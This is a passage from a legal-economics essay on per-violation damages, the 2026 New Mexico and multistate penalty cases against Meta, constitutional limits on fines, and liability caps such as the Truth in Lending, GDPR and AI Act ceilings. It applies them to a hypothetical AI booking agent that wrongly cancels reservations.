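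A company can also limit the total it owes by committing fewer violations. In *United States v. Dish Network* (2020), a case about millions of unlawful sales calls, the Seventh Circuit had little sympathy for a company that faced a huge penalty only because it had committed a huge number of violations. Reductions can also favour the worst offenders. The caller in *Golan* paid $32 million for 3.2 million calls, while a company that paid the full $500 per call would owe the same amount for only about 65,000 calls.

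These arguments are strong where a legislature set the amount with large classes in mind, but often it did not. When the Telephone Consumer Protection Act was before the Senate in 1991, its sponsor, Ernest Hollings, said he hoped people would bring their claims in small claims courts. New York went further and barred class actions for fixed damages of the kind at issue in *Montera*, unless a statute specifically allows them. The buyers could sue as a class only because the Supreme Court held in 2010 that this bar does not apply in federal court. The legislature chose the $550 per sale, but enforcing a $91 million total that no legislator considered shows less respect for the legislature than it seems to.

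Lower damages per call for a huge campaign can be correct, for the same reason that a falling scale can be, so the objection to volume discounts is also weaker than it looks. A better criticism is that a judge makes the reduction afterwards, with less information than a legislature has and without public debate.

### What a late and unpredictable cut does to incentives

A firm decides how much to spend on prevention years before a judge decides how much to cut the damages, and it has no good way to tell which total to plan for. This uncertainty doesn't matter for cheap precautions. Even if the travel firm planned for the lowest total in the table, $40 million, its even chance of having to pay would make its expected liability $20 million, so it would make the $5 million fix. But it would not pay $40 million for the human check. If it planned for $900 million, it might drop a useful agent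 altogether.

The possibility of a cut also does little to relieve the pressure to settle, because a company has to lose at trial before it can ask for one. Klotz, of the law firm O'Melveny & Myers, wants judges to decide as early as possible whether a total is constitutional. An early ruling would help both sides bargain, but the judge would not yet have heard the evidence about culpability, one of the factors in that decision. A sensible compromise would be for the judge to announce a provisional range soon after certifying a class.

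It also matters whether the judge reduces the amount owed per violation or the total. In *Golan* the judge reduced the amount per call, so twice as many calls would have cost the company twice as much. If a judge instead awards the largest total the company can survive, that total acts as a cap, and once the company expects to reach it, further violations add nothing to the damages it expects to pay. The Illinois Supreme Court's suggestion in *Cothron* that judges avoid destroying a business carries this risk.

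Waiting to see how many people file claims, as in *Wakefield*, makes the total depend on how well the administrator finds people and how easy the form is, neither of which has much to do with the harm. It also gives the defendant a reason to hope that people don't hear about the money. In the Flo settlements, Donato objected to a projected claims rate of 6%, according to OpenClassActions' *$59.5M Flo Health App Privacy Settlement for Past Users in the U.S*. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Flo Privacy Plaintiffs Want Meta’s Help Contacting Class* (2026) reports that the users asked him to make Meta do more to help find class members. If Donato let Meta keep whatever nobody claimed from the verdict, Meta would save $5,000 for each person the administrator failed to reach.

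### Finding an anchor for the amount

Klotz argues that judges should use the punitive damages cases as a guide. This can work in a case like *Montera*, where the jury put a figure on the loss. But a ratio of damages to loss can't be calculated where nobody has measured the loss, as in most cases over fixed damages. The *State Farm* ratios also take little account of how likely the wrongdoer was to escape liability.

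A better starting point is the harm divided by the chance of having to pay. The Seventh Circuit recommended a similar approach in *Dish Network*, telling a trial judge to start with the harm rather than the company's wealth, then multiply it to account for undetected violations. That case concerned payments to governments under statutes that gave the judge discretion, but the reasoning applies equally well to private claimants.

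The formula can also be used to check a proposed award. Dividing the loss by the award gives the chance of having to pay at which that award would be right. In *Montera*, $8.3 million would be right if a company that deceived buyers in this way had about a one-in-six chance of having to pay, and $91 million would be right if the chance was about one in sixty. How likely such a company was to have to pay is a far more definite question than whether $91 million is "obviously unreasonable", and lawyers can bring evidence on it, such as how many similar products had drawn lawsuits and how those lawsuits ended.

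The FCC has valued the nuisance of an unlawful robocall at about 10 cents, which seems low for a call that interrupts dinner. At that value, the $500 minimum would be right only if callers had to pay for one call in 5,000, and the $10 in *Golan* only if they had to pay for one in 100. Even at $1 per call, ViSalus's calls would have done less than $2 million of harm, and the $925 million in damages would make sense only if such callers almost never had to pay.

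The Flo case is harder because nobody has estimated the harm in dollars. An award of $5,000 per person would be right if the loss of privacy was worth $500 to each woman and Meta had a one-in-ten chance of having to pay. Neither assumption is absurd, since the information was about the women's periods and pregnancies and they couldn't see the software at work. If the loss was worth $100 and the chance was one in five, the right award would be $500 each, or $800 million for 1.6 million people. Donato could ask both sides for evidence on the two numbers, including surveys of what people would accept for such data, although the answers vary a great deal with the wording.

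Google's $48 million settlement is a poor guide to the award against Meta, because Google and the claimants agreed on it while guessing what a court might do. Meta's gain from the data is more useful, but mainly for setting a minimum award.

A judge who applies the Constitution can't simply choose the best total, though. *Williams* permits a reduction only when the award is extreme, which implies that the judge should cut it no further than the highest justifiable amount. Suppose the evidence showed that the travel firm's chance of having to pay was between 20% and 80%. The formula would then give a total between $75 million and $300 million. A judge who defers to the legislature should use the 20% figure and order $300 million, or $50 per cancellation instead of $1,000. That is two and a half times the best total, but the firm could pay it, and an appeals court could check how the judge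 calculated it.

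## When the state collects: the penalty cases against Meta in 2026

A state can sue for civil penalties without a victim coming forward or a judge certifying a class, so one official can seek a penalty for conduct that affected everyone in the state. Three cases against Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, tested this in 2026. New Mexico won two, one over child safety and one over privacy, and a large group of states settled the third, over teenagers' addiction to social media. None led to a verdict on what an AI model wrote or did, but they show what per-violation rules produce when one company's conduct reaches millions of people.

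Both New Mexico cases relied on the state's Unfair Practices Act, which allows up to $5,000 for each wilful violation. In both, a jury counted the violations.

### Child safety: 37,500 violations on each count

New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023, after state agents had posed as children on its platforms and recorded the sexual solicitations they received. The state argued that Meta had assured the public that teenagers were safe while its own research found otherwise. *Meta faces $375m penalty as jury finds liability in N.M. social media* (Dinzeo, Hughes and Swift, 2026) reports that the state's lawyers calculated the penalty by multiplying $5,000 by 208,700, the average number of teenage users. They then doubled the result because they alleged both deceptive and unconscionable practices, which brought the total to $2.09 billion. On March 24, 2026, the jury chose the maximum of $5,000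 per violation but found only 37,500 violations on each count, for a total of $375 million.

Judge Bryan Biedscheid had told the jury to decide how many people under 18 used the platform because they were not properly informed of the risks, or would have stayed away if they had been, according to New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). The state assumed that this was true of every teenage user. The jury's figure is 18% of the state's. One juror, Linda Payton, said that the jury had compromised on the number of teenagers affected, and that she thought each child was worth the maximum, according to Associated Press' *New Mexico jury says Meta harms children's mental health and safety* (2026). A 2022 Meta presentation reported signs of problematic use in 18.3% of Instagram's teenage users, which would be about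 38,000 of the 208,700. This is close to the jury's figure, but Payton's account suggests that the match is a coincidence.

The instruction is good because it ties the number of violations to people whose behaviour the deception changed. Doubling the penalty is harder to defend. If the 37,500 teenagers are the same on both counts, Meta owes $10,000 for each of them instead of $5,000 only because the state brought two legal claims over much the same conduct.

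In May, Biedscheid held a second trial without a jury to decide whether Meta had created a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the whole public. He decided that it had, and on August 6 ordered Meta to pay another $567 million into a fund to abate the harm, including $420 million for treating young people. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan compares this to paying for an environmental clean-up, whereas the $375 million punishes past conduct. The judge also calculated the sum differently, starting from an economist's estimate of what screening, treatment and prevention would cost. He rejected the state's 15-year plan because it would have paid for harms beyond those that exist today, and the fund instead covers five years.

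The $567 million is therefore the only court-ordered sum in the three cases whose calculation started from the cost of a harm. Its weakness is that the state could collect twice for the same treatment. Biedscheid accepted that teenagers in New Mexico use YouTube and TikTok more than Meta's platforms, but held that other companies' contributions did not excuse Meta. If the state later wins money from TikTok for the same crisis, a judge will have to subtract what Meta has already paid to avoid double payment.

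### What the share price can and can't show

Meta's shares rose 5% in after-hours trading on the day of the March verdict. They fell by less than half a percent after the August order, according to *Meta hit with half-billion fine, compared by judge to polluting factory* (Ortutay and Yu, 2026). The verdict and the order total $942 million, which Meta earned in less than six days in 2025.

The rise in Meta's share price is poor evidence that the penalty was too small to matter, though many people took it as proof. Share prices respond to surprises, so a large penalty can raise them if investors expected a larger one. With Meta worth about $1.5 trillion, a 5% rise is $75 billion, or 200 times the penalty, so something other than the penalty's size must have moved the price. Comparing the penalty with Meta's profit is also a mistake, because the right penalty, *D* = *H* / *p*, does not depend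 on the company's wealth.

New Mexico also had only 2.1 million residents in 2020, about 0.6% of the US population. If every state had won the same amount per resident, Meta would owe roughly $150 billion.

### What the child safety case means for AI

The jury counted misinformed teenagers rather than posts, recommendations or messages, so its verdict gives no guidance on how many violations a developer commits when a model gives a million users the same harmful answer. The verdict is more relevant to advertising, because a developer that calls a chatbot safe for children while knowing otherwise could owe $5,000 for each child in New Mexico who would not have used it if properly informed.

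The judge's order is more directly relevant to AI. Meta's recommendation algorithms had introduced adults to children, and in a 2019 internal test, 26% of the accounts that Instagram recommended to "groomers" belonged to teenagers. Biedscheid nevertheless refused to order changes to the algorithms. He found the state's proposals vague and thought they would probably conflict with free speech and with Section 230, the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. He also declined to restrict autoplay and endless scrolling, partly because Meta's competitors use the same features and were not in court.

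Biedscheid was stricter about chatbots. He ordered Meta to prevent its AI chatbots from having romantic or sexualized interactions with users under 18 in New Mexico, and to stop adults there from using them to simulate such interactions with a child. Meta had expressed surprise that people were not using the chatbots as intended, but he thought it should have expected misuse. Other judges may well apply that reasoning to other developers, but it supports an order to change the product and does not set a penalty for each conversation.

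### Privacy: 43.9 million violations from 26 statements

The second New Mexico case grew out of the Cambridge Analytica scandal. A personality quiz on Facebook had harvested data from roughly 87 million profiles, and Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, used the data to target advertisements in the 2016 election. New Mexico sued in 2021 over Facebook's public statements from 2010 to 2021 about privacy, misinformation and hate speech. These statements included Mark Zuckerberg's 2010 assurance that Facebook would never sell users' information, according to Hendricks (2026), in *Potential $219 billion penalty*.

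On September 25, 2026, the jury found 26 of 29 statements misleading. Knauth and Novak Jones (2026) explain in *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed* that the jury then multiplied the statements by their potential audience in the state. This produced 43,899,720 violations, an average of 1.69 million people per statement. New Mexico had about 1.4 million active Facebook users, but for some statements the jury accepted the state's argument that Facebook had deceived all 2.1 million residents, as ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026) reports. The total is consistent with counting every resident for about 11 statements and every active user for the other 15.

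The jury also found five violations for unconscionable practices, bringing the total to 43,899,725. At $5,000 each, those five were worth $25,000. The 26 misleading statements would have been worth at most $130,000 if the jury had counted each one once, but it counted them by potential audience, which made them worth $219.5 billion.

Two juries in Santa Fe applied the same statute to Meta in the same year. The jury in the child safety case counted teenagers who used a platform because Meta had not properly informed them of its risks, while the other counted everyone who might have heard a statement, up to 26 times each. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, saw duplication and asked how often one company can dupe the same person. A company can deceive someone more than once, since a promise about data differs from a promise about hate speech. But a tenth reassurance probably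 does less harm than the first, and a person who never heard any of them was not deceived.

### The $25 billion judgment

Judge Francis Mathew set the penalty on October 21. He held that the violations justified the maximum of nearly $219.5 billion, then cut it to $25 billion, or about $570 per violation. *'No corporation is too powerful'* (Hendricks, 2026) sets out his reasons. Facebook's deceptive statements spanned more than 11 years, and many came from Zuckerberg and Sheryl Sandberg, then its chief operating officer. Facebook kept making promises after its employees had warned that it could not keep them. It promised to tell users when apps misused their data, but notified the users of only two apps out of thousands. Apps linked to misuse had accessed the data of at least 1.1 million New Mexicans. Mathew called the lies "systematically broadcast", according to Law360's *Meta Owes $25B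 After NM Data Privacy Trial*.

Meta had proposed no more than $3.45 billion. The state had sought between $35 billion and $40 billion, still less than a fifth of what the act allowed. It argued that Meta would change only if the penalty affected its share price. Meta's shares were trading 2% higher after the announcement.

The reasons that Hendricks reports justify a severe penalty, but they don't show why it should be $25 billion rather than $10 billion or $50 billion. Spread over 1.4 million users, $25 billion is about $17,900 each, far more than Facebook can have earned from showing one person advertisements for 11 years. If the false promises caused each user a $500 loss of privacy, the total loss was $700 million. Under the formula, $25 billion would then be right if a company that behaved this way had a one-in-36 chance of having to pay, and Meta's $3.45 billion would be right if the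 chance was about one in five. A low chance is plausible, since Cambridge Analytica came to light through a whistleblower and journalists, but one in 36 seems too low for a company under so much scrutiny. A loss of $2,000 per user would make $25 billion much easier to justify, but nobody at trial had to put a figure on the loss.

Meta told ABC News that it would appeal (*Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for violating consumer protection*, 2026), and its chief legal officer called the lawsuit an attempt to "impose a tax on speech". The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, expects an appeal to take three or four years. Interest accrues in the meantime at 15% a year, or about $10.3 million a day, so four years of simple interest would add $15 billion if the judgment were upheld in full.

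Peter Ormerod, a law professor at Villanova University, thinks the count is the most vulnerable part of the judgment, because the state never proved that particular people saw the statements or relied on them. Daryl Lim of Penn State Dickinson Law points out that size alone does not invalidate the penalty, since the act allows one for every wilful violation. Both could be right, because an appeals court could accept the size of the penalty and still require the state to show who was deceived.

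Torrez wants the legislature to revise the act because the $5,000 maximum has not changed in more than 50 years. Lawmakers should first define what counts as a violation, because if they raised the maximum to $25,000 without changing how violations are counted, the same verdict would support a penalty of $1.1 trillion.

### What the privacy case means for AI

The 26 statements came from a company and its executives, so this verdict also concerns what a firm says about its product. AI developers say a great deal about theirs, and California's SB 53 requires the largest to publish their safety frameworks. If a single inaccurate sentence can count as a separate violation for each of New Mexico's 2.1 million residents, the penalty in that state alone could be up to $10.5 billion. The travel firm could owe that much for one false line about its booking agent, even though it might have only about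 12,000 customers in the state, with combined losses of $360,000. A cautious company would publish as little as possible about how its systems behave, which would make them harder for outsiders to judge.

The evidence in a case about a chatbot's false answers would be much better than it was against Meta, because a company's logs normally record which account received which answer. A state could therefore count actual recipients instead of a potential audience, though it would still have to decide whether to count people who never believed the answer.

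### The Excessive Fines Clause

Meta argues that a penalty this large violates due process and the Excessive Fines Clause of the Eighth Amendment. Due process also limits damages owed to private claimants, while the Excessive Fines Clause applies to payments that a government collects as punishment. In *Timbs v. Indiana* (2019), the Supreme Court confirmed that the clause also binds the states. The clause probably does not cover the $567 million abatement fund, because that money pays for repair.

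The leading case on the Excessive Fines Clause is *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998). Hosep Bajakajian tried to fly out of Los Angeles with $357,144 in cash without filing the report that federal law required. He had obtained the money lawfully and was taking it abroad to pay a debt. The government wanted to keep all of it. The Supreme Court ruled against the government five to four, holding that a punitive forfeiture violates the clause if it is "grossly disproportional" to the gravity of the offence.

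The Court did not require strict proportionality, because legislatures have the main responsibility for fixing punishments and judges can gauge the gravity of an offence only roughly. It then considered how serious Bajakajian's offence was. He had failed to report the money and had committed no related crime. He was not a drug trafficker, money launderer or tax evader, the law's main targets. Under the sentencing guidelines he faced at most six months in prison and a $5,000 fine. The harm was slight, because the government had lost only the information that the cash was leaving the country.

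On most of these points Meta is in a weaker position. Its violations were wilful and went on for years, and the Unfair Practices Act specifically forbids misleading consumers, though the harm is open to dispute. New Mexico will also stress that $25 billion is only 11% of the maximum penalty the act allowed. But that maximum is so high only because the jury multiplied by the potential audience. It is weak evidence of what legislators thought misleading statements deserved, since they set the $5,000 figure decades before Facebook existed.

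Federal courts have upheld penalties far larger than the loss under other per-violation rules. In *Yates v. Pinellas Hematology & Oncology* (2021), a medical practice had submitted 214 false claims to Medicare, costing the government $755.54. The statutory minimum produced about $1.18 million in penalties, more than 1,500 times the loss, and the Eleventh Circuit found this constitutional. There, however, the government had received all 214 claims.

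New Mexico's courts may never need to decide whether $25 billion is grossly disproportional. Courts generally prefer to interpret a statute when doing so avoids a constitutional ruling. If they hold that the act counts only people who saw a statement, the penalty could fall enough to make that ruling unnecessary. The Supreme Court also left open in *Bajakajian* whether a judge should consider what the wrongdoer can afford. Ability to pay hardly matters for Meta, which made about $60 billion in 2025, but it would matter greatly for the travel firm, which could not pay a $6 billion penalty.

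### The multistate demand and settlement

The largest demand never reached a verdict. In July 2026, California and three other states sought $1.4 trillion in penalties for Facebook's and Instagram's effects on young users (Miller, *Four states want Meta to pay $1.4 trillion in youth addiction case*, 2026). That was close to the value of the whole company. *State AGs Want Meta Fined $1.4 Trillion* (MediaPost, 2026) reports that the states relied on their own consumer laws and the federal children's privacy law, and that Meta asked the judge to stop them from putting the figure to a jury. The trial opened in Oakland in August. On August 26, Meta settled the claims of 47 states by agreeing to pay $17 billion and add child-safety measures to Facebook and Instagram (Associated Press, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026).

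The settlement decides no legal question about social media or AI. Together with the two New Mexico cases, it shows that a penalty total can shrink in different ways.

| Case | Starting figure | Result | Share left | What reduced it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Mexico, child safety | $2.09 billion | $375 million | 18% | The jury found fewer violations |
| New Mexico, privacy | $219.5 billion | $25 billion | 11% | The judge cut the total |
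| Multistate | $1.4 trillion, for four states | $17 billion, for 47 states | 1.2% | The parties settled |

A lower count weakens incentives the least, because the penalty still depends on how many people the company misled. Meta can reduce what it owes by warning more teenagers. But jurors who compromise on a number give no reasons for it, and another jury hearing the same evidence might have settled on 10,000 or 100,000.

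A judge who cuts the total penalty can explain why, and an appeals court can review the decision. But states that expect a cut have little reason to count violations carefully, because they can claim the largest number and rely on the judge to reduce the penalty to a tolerable amount.

A settlement is the quickest of the three, and it can include design changes that a judge would hesitate to impose on one company. But the amount depends partly on what the company fears a court might order. Paying $17 billion is a fair bargain for a company that sees a 1.2% chance of owing $1.4 trillion, and also for one that sees an even chance of losing but expects a judge to allow only $34 billion. An outsider can't tell which calculation Meta made. If it made the first, the settlement was based on a sum that almost nobody expected a court to order.

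### When many states charge for the same conduct

A statement on a website or a new version of an AI model reaches every state at once, so each state can seek its own penalty for a single company decision. If penalties across the country matched New Mexico's rate in the privacy case, about $11,900 per resident, they would total $3.9 trillion, more than twice Meta's value.

Facebook paid the Federal Trade Commission $5 billion in 2019 over its handling of users' data, and later settled a class action by users for $725 million. Hendricks reports that Meta paid $459 million in the summer of 2026 to resolve the data claims of 46 states and two territories, an average of less than $10 million each. New Mexico's judgment is about 2,600 times that average. ABC News, however, describes the release of the states' data claims as part of the August settlement, which it says was for $18 billion and involved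 48 states.

Several states can punish the same conduct without charging for the same harm twice. Suppose the travel firm's 2 million customers are spread equally across the 50 states. If each state charges $60 for each of its own 40,000 customers, it collects $2.4 million, and the firm pays $120 million in total, which is the right amount. If each state instead charges for all 2 million customers, the firm pays $6 billion. The firm also pays too much if its customers recover $120 million in a class action and the states then collect another $120 million for the same cancellations.

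A state can unintentionally charge for the whole scheme. New Mexico's lawyers wanted a penalty large enough to affect Meta's share price. If one such penalty is enough to change the company, penalties of that size from the other 49 states would be excessive. The multiplier for escaping liability can cause the same error. Suppose each state reasons that it had only a one-in-20 chance of making the travel firm pay, and so charges $600 for a $30 loss. Once one state has proved its case, the others can use much of the same evidence. If all 50 then collect, the firm owes $1.2 billion, ten times the right amount. The multiplier should depend on the chance that the firm has to pay for the fault at all.

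The Constitution offers some protection. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), an Alabama buyer had lost about $4,000 because BMW had not told him that his new car had been repainted. The jury awarded $4 million in punitive damages, apparently by multiplying his loss by about 1,000 similar cars, only 14 of which BMW had sold in Alabama. The state's highest court halved the award, and the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the reduced award. It held that a state may not punish a company to change its lawful conduct in other states. New Mexico's count is within that limit because it includes only the state's own residents. The rule does not, however, address penalties that are too high in every state.

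Under European privacy law, when a company handles personal data across the European Union, the regulator in the country of its main European establishment normally leads the case, and the other regulators can object to its draft decision. American states have only voluntary coalitions, and New Mexico's results give states a reason to leave them. Its $942 million in the child safety case is more than twice the average of $362 million that the 47 settling states will receive, although it has fewer residents than most of them. New Mexico risked losing two trials, and both judgments still face appeals. If the judgments survive, attorneys general in other states will find it harder to explain why they settled.

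A legislature can prevent a company from being charged twice for the same harm by requiring judges to count only the state's residents and to deduct what the company has already paid for harm to them. Such a deduction wouldn't fix a penalty that was too high to begin with. New Mexico's share of the Federal Trade Commission's $5 billion penalty, by population, is about $32 million, which would reduce the $25 billion judgment by roughly a tenth of one percent.

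## Setting a ceiling in advance

A legislature can cap the total award in advance so that judges do not have to reduce it after the verdict. A firm then knows the most it can owe before it acts, which makes the risk easier to insure, as with the limits on nuclear operators' liability. But a firm that has reached the cap pays nothing for doing more harm, so a cap suits a wrong that software can repeat millions of times only if the firm must still pay more for each further repetition.

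### *Ratner* and the Truth in Lending cap

The best-known American cap grew out of a dispute over a credit card statement. The Truth in Lending Act of 1968 requires lenders to tell consumers what their credit costs. Chemical Bank sent Michael Ratner a statement that showed a balance of $191.58 but no yearly interest rate, because it had not yet charged him any interest. He sued and won, which entitled him under the Act to at least $100 plus his lawyers' fees, without proof of any loss. Ratner also wanted to represent about 130,000 other cardholders, whose awards would have come to $13 million.

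In *Ratner v. Chemical Bank New York Trust Co.* (1972), Judge Marvin Frankel refused to certify the class. He thought $13 million would be a "horrendous, possibly annihilating punishment" for a technical violation. Even if Ratner had seen the 18% rate and borrowed elsewhere at 6%, he would have saved less than $2. Frankel also thought a class unnecessary, since an award of $100 plus legal fees gave individuals enough reason to sue.

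A loss of $2 for each of 130,000 cardholders comes to $260,000, so $13 million was at least 50 times the harm. But without a class, the bank owed Ratner $100 and his lawyers about $20,000, or 15 cents per cardholder. Paying legal fees gets the first claimant to court but doesn't make the bank liable to the other 129,999 cardholders. Frankel mentioned a middle course, a class limited to people who could prove an actual loss and who would recover only that loss. Ratner had not asked for one, and both sides agreed that the Act's $100 minimum ruled it out.

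Most other judges followed Frankel. Later in 1972, a federal court in Illinois noted in *Kroll v. Cities Service Oil Company* that all but one of the district courts it knew of had since found class actions inappropriate in Truth in Lending cases. Congress amended the law in 1974, and the amendment history in the U.S. Code's *Civil liability* section shows how the cap developed.

| Year | Change |
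|---|---|
| 1974 | No minimum for each class member, and a cap on the total at $100,000 or 1% of the lender's net worth, whichever is less |
| 1976 | $500,000 replaces $100,000 |
| 1980 | One cap covers every class action over the same failure by the same lender |
| 2010 | $1 million replaces $500,000 |

The 1980 change stopped lawyers from multiplying the cap by splitting one class into several. The 2010 increase was smaller than it looks, because prices had nearly quadrupled since 1976. Because the lesser figure applies, the 1% limit matters only for lenders worth less than $100 million. A bank worth $200 billion can owe at most $1 million, or 0.0005% of its net worth.

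The cap applies only to statutory damages. The lender must also pay for actual losses and legal fees, but these payments add less than they might because most federal appeals courts require borrowers to show that they relied on the faulty disclosure, which is hard to prove for a whole class.

A House bill from 2001, *H.R. 1054*, would have changed the cap from the lesser of two amounts to the greater, with one amount being the maximum award in an individual suit multiplied by the number of class members. The bill would have raised one such maximum to $5,000. For Ratner's 130,000 cardholders, that comes to $650 million, which would have brought back Frankel's problem in a worse form. The bill did not become law, and the U.S. Code still has the older limit of $500,000 or 1% of net worth for class actions over electronic payments.

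There is little evidence on how the cap affected lawsuits, and most of it is indirect. The cap removed Frankel's main reason for refusing a class, and judges became more willing to certify Truth in Lending cases. But it also made each member's share tiny. If 130,000 cardholders split $1 million, each gets $7.69, while a cardholder who sues alone over a credit card account can now claim at least $500. Some judges have refused to certify classes under the similar cap in the debt collection law because the members would receive so little.

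The cap didn't end lenders' fear of class actions either, because capping one remedy makes the uncapped ones more attractive. The cap doesn't cover cancellation of a mortgage, which can cost a lender all its interest and fees on the loan. In 1994 a federal appeals court let a borrower cancel partly because the lender had wrongly disclosed a $22 courier fee. Lawyers brought class actions on this theory, and in 1995 Congress barred judges from certifying certain classes of refinancing borrowers for four and a half months while it worked on new rules.

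### Fines tied to turnover

European fines have ceilings that grow with the company. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. For the more serious infringements, the maximum is €20 million or 4% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher, according to Hunton Andrews Kurth's *EDPB Publishes Guidelines on the Calculation of Administrative Fines Under the GDPR*. For Meta, whose 2025 revenue was about $200 billion, the maximum would be about $8 billion rather than €20 million. New Mexico's $25 billion judgment is about three times that $8 billion maximum.

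Under the GDPR, the regulator also chooses an amount below the ceiling instead of setting a penalty per violation, and the number of people affected is one of several factors. Hunton Andrews Kurth notes that the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, tells them not to treat the calculation as mere arithmetic. Fines seldom come near the limit. Meta's €1.2 billion fine in 2023, a record at the time, was about 1% of its turnover.

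If a company breaks several GDPR rules through "the same or linked processing operations", its total fine cannot exceed the ceiling for the gravest infringement. Regulators treat operations as linked if they result from one decision and are close in purpose, place and time. For example, a bank that requests a customer's credit report and then stores it has committed a single act. But if an employer runs an unlawful background check and, weeks later, fails to report an unrelated data breach, each infringement can lead to a separate fine up to its own ceiling.

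The wording covers breaches of "several provisions", so it doesn't strictly apply to a company that breaks one provision many times. Regulators extend the limit to that case because otherwise a company that broke one rule repeatedly could be fined more than one that broke many different rules. Several waves of unlawful marketing emails in one day therefore share a ceiling. The cancellations by the travel firm's agent all follow from one decision, so they would probably share a ceiling too if they broke the GDPR.

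The less serious infringements still count when the regulator sets the fine below that ceiling. In 2021 the Irish regulator had planned to fine WhatsApp at most €50 million. The European board told it, among other things, to consider all the infringements and not just the gravest, and the final fine was €225 million.

The EU's AI Act uses the same method with different percentages. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the text after a July 2026 amendment that delayed many of the duties. The table shows the maximum fine for each kind of breach. The higher figure normally applies.

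| Breach | Maximum fine | When the duty applies |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses of AI | €35 million or 7% of turnover | February 2, 2025; December 2, 2026 for certain systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent |
| Transparency duties | €15 million or 3% | August 2, 2026; December 2, 2026 for marking the output of generative systems already on the market |
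| Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | €15 million or 3% | December 2, 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | €15 million or 3% | August 2, 2028 |
| Duties of general-purpose model developers | €15 million or 3% | August 2, 2025, with fines from August 2, 2026 |
| Giving authorities misleading information | €7.5 million or 1% | August 2, 2025 |

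The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that the duties for uses such as hiring were originally due to take effect in August 2026. Developers of general-purpose models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

The Act's list of factors deals with two problems that American penalty cases leave open. Authorities should consider the number of people affected and the damage each suffered, so a fine below the ceiling can reflect how often an act was repeated without being multiplied by the number of repetitions. They should also consider fines that other authorities have already imposed for the same conduct, which reduces the risk of two fines for one harm.

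For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two figures applies. A start-up with a turnover of €10 million can owe at most €300,000 for breaching a transparency duty, instead of €15 million. The lower ceiling protects start-ups from ruin, but it rests on the assumption that a small company can do only a little harm, which is often untrue of one that runs an AI model.

### The European cap for identical defects

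The rule that came closest to capping liability for one fault copied many times applied to physical products. The European Communities' Product Liability Directive (*Council Directive 85/374/EEC*, 1985) made producers liable for defective products without proof of fault. Article 16 let each member country limit a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries caused by "identical items with the same defect". The limit had to be at least 70 million ECU, which the euro later replaced one for one.

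The directive's preamble described financial ceilings as inappropriate given the legal traditions of most member states, but allowed them as a compromise because a few countries had different traditions. It also planned a review after ten years. That review, the European Commission's *Application of Directive 85/374 on Liability for Defective Products* (2001), found that three countries had adopted a ceiling: Germany at 160 million marks, Spain at 10.5 billion pesetas and Portugal at 10 billion escudos. At the rates used when these currencies joined the euro, the ceilings were worth about €82 million, €63 million and €50 million. The Spanish and Portuguese ceilings had fallen below the directive's minimum of 70 million in the common currency because the directive had converted that minimum into national currencies at 1985 exchange rates.

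The European Commission knew of no case in Germany or Spain in which the ceiling had prevented victims from being fully compensated, and had no data from Portugal. This is weak evidence that the ceilings were high enough, because few cases had tested them. Germany had only about 30 reported decisions under the directive, and its insurers said that 90% of product liability claims settled out of court. Victims could also sue under ordinary negligence law, where the ceiling did not apply.

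Software makes a test of the ceiling more likely. Suppose a fault in an insulin pump's software injures 5,000 people, whose losses average €100,000 and total €500 million. Germany's ceiling later rose to €85 million, and German law cuts every award in proportion once the total exceeds it, so each person would receive an average of €17,000 unless they could prove negligence. The producer would have a strong reason to argue that every version of the software had "the same defect", since a second defect would mean a second ceiling.

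The 2024 directive that replaces the 1985 one explicitly covers software and no longer lets countries set a ceiling. *Product Liability*, a brief on the proposal by the think tank cep, explains that the Commission wanted to abolish both the ceiling and a rule that excluded property damage below €500. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2022)495* (2022) argued that the old rules "excessively limited" claims, though its example was the €500 rule, not the ceiling. The final directive's preamble gives consumer protection as the reason for forbidding national ceilings. The case for keeping them was weak, since only three countries had adopted one by 2001 and nobody had shown that producers needed it.

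Countries must put the new rules into national law by December 9, 2026. The rules apply to products that reach the market after that date, according to the European Parliament's *New Product Liability Directive*. Germany's €85 million limit, which The Insurer's *Product liability 2.0* (2024) mentions, can therefore still apply to older products. Neither directive would help the travel firm's customers, because both cover death, injury and damage to property or data but not a purely financial loss such as a cancelled booking.

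### What repetition costs beyond the cap

The table applies each kind of ceiling to the travel firm, whose agent makes 200,000 wrongful cancellations a day for 30 days. It assumes the law charges the right price of $20 per cancellation until the total reaches the ceiling. The last column shows the cost of precautions that would have prevented all $60 million of harm but the firm would skip because they cost more than it expects to pay.

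| Ceiling | Most the firm can owe | Time until it reaches the ceiling | Worthwhile precautions it skips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth in Lending | $1 million | 6 hours | $500,000 to $60 million |
| AI Act, 3% | $30 million | 7.5 days | $15 million to $60 million |
| GDPR, 4% | $40 million | 10 days | $20 million to $60 million |
| AI Act, 7% | $70 million | 17.5 days | $35 million to $60 million |

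Under the first ceiling, the firm would not make even the $5 million fix. If the customers could also prove their actual losses, as the Truth in Lending Act allows, the firm would owe another $60 million and would make the fix, but the $1 million would then hardly matter. Under the 4% ceiling the firm makes the fix but does not buy the $40 million human check. The 4 million cancellations after the tenth day do another $40 million of harm but add nothing to what the firm owes.

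A cap discourages partial precautions even more. Suppose $1 million of monitoring would have caught the fault after 15 days, halving the harm. Without a cap, the right total would fall from $120 million to $60 million, and the firm would save an expected $30 million. With a $40 million cap, the firm owes $40 million either way, so the monitoring saves it nothing. This matters for AI because developers can rarely rule out every fault in advance, and much of the useful work is noticing faults early and limiting the damage.

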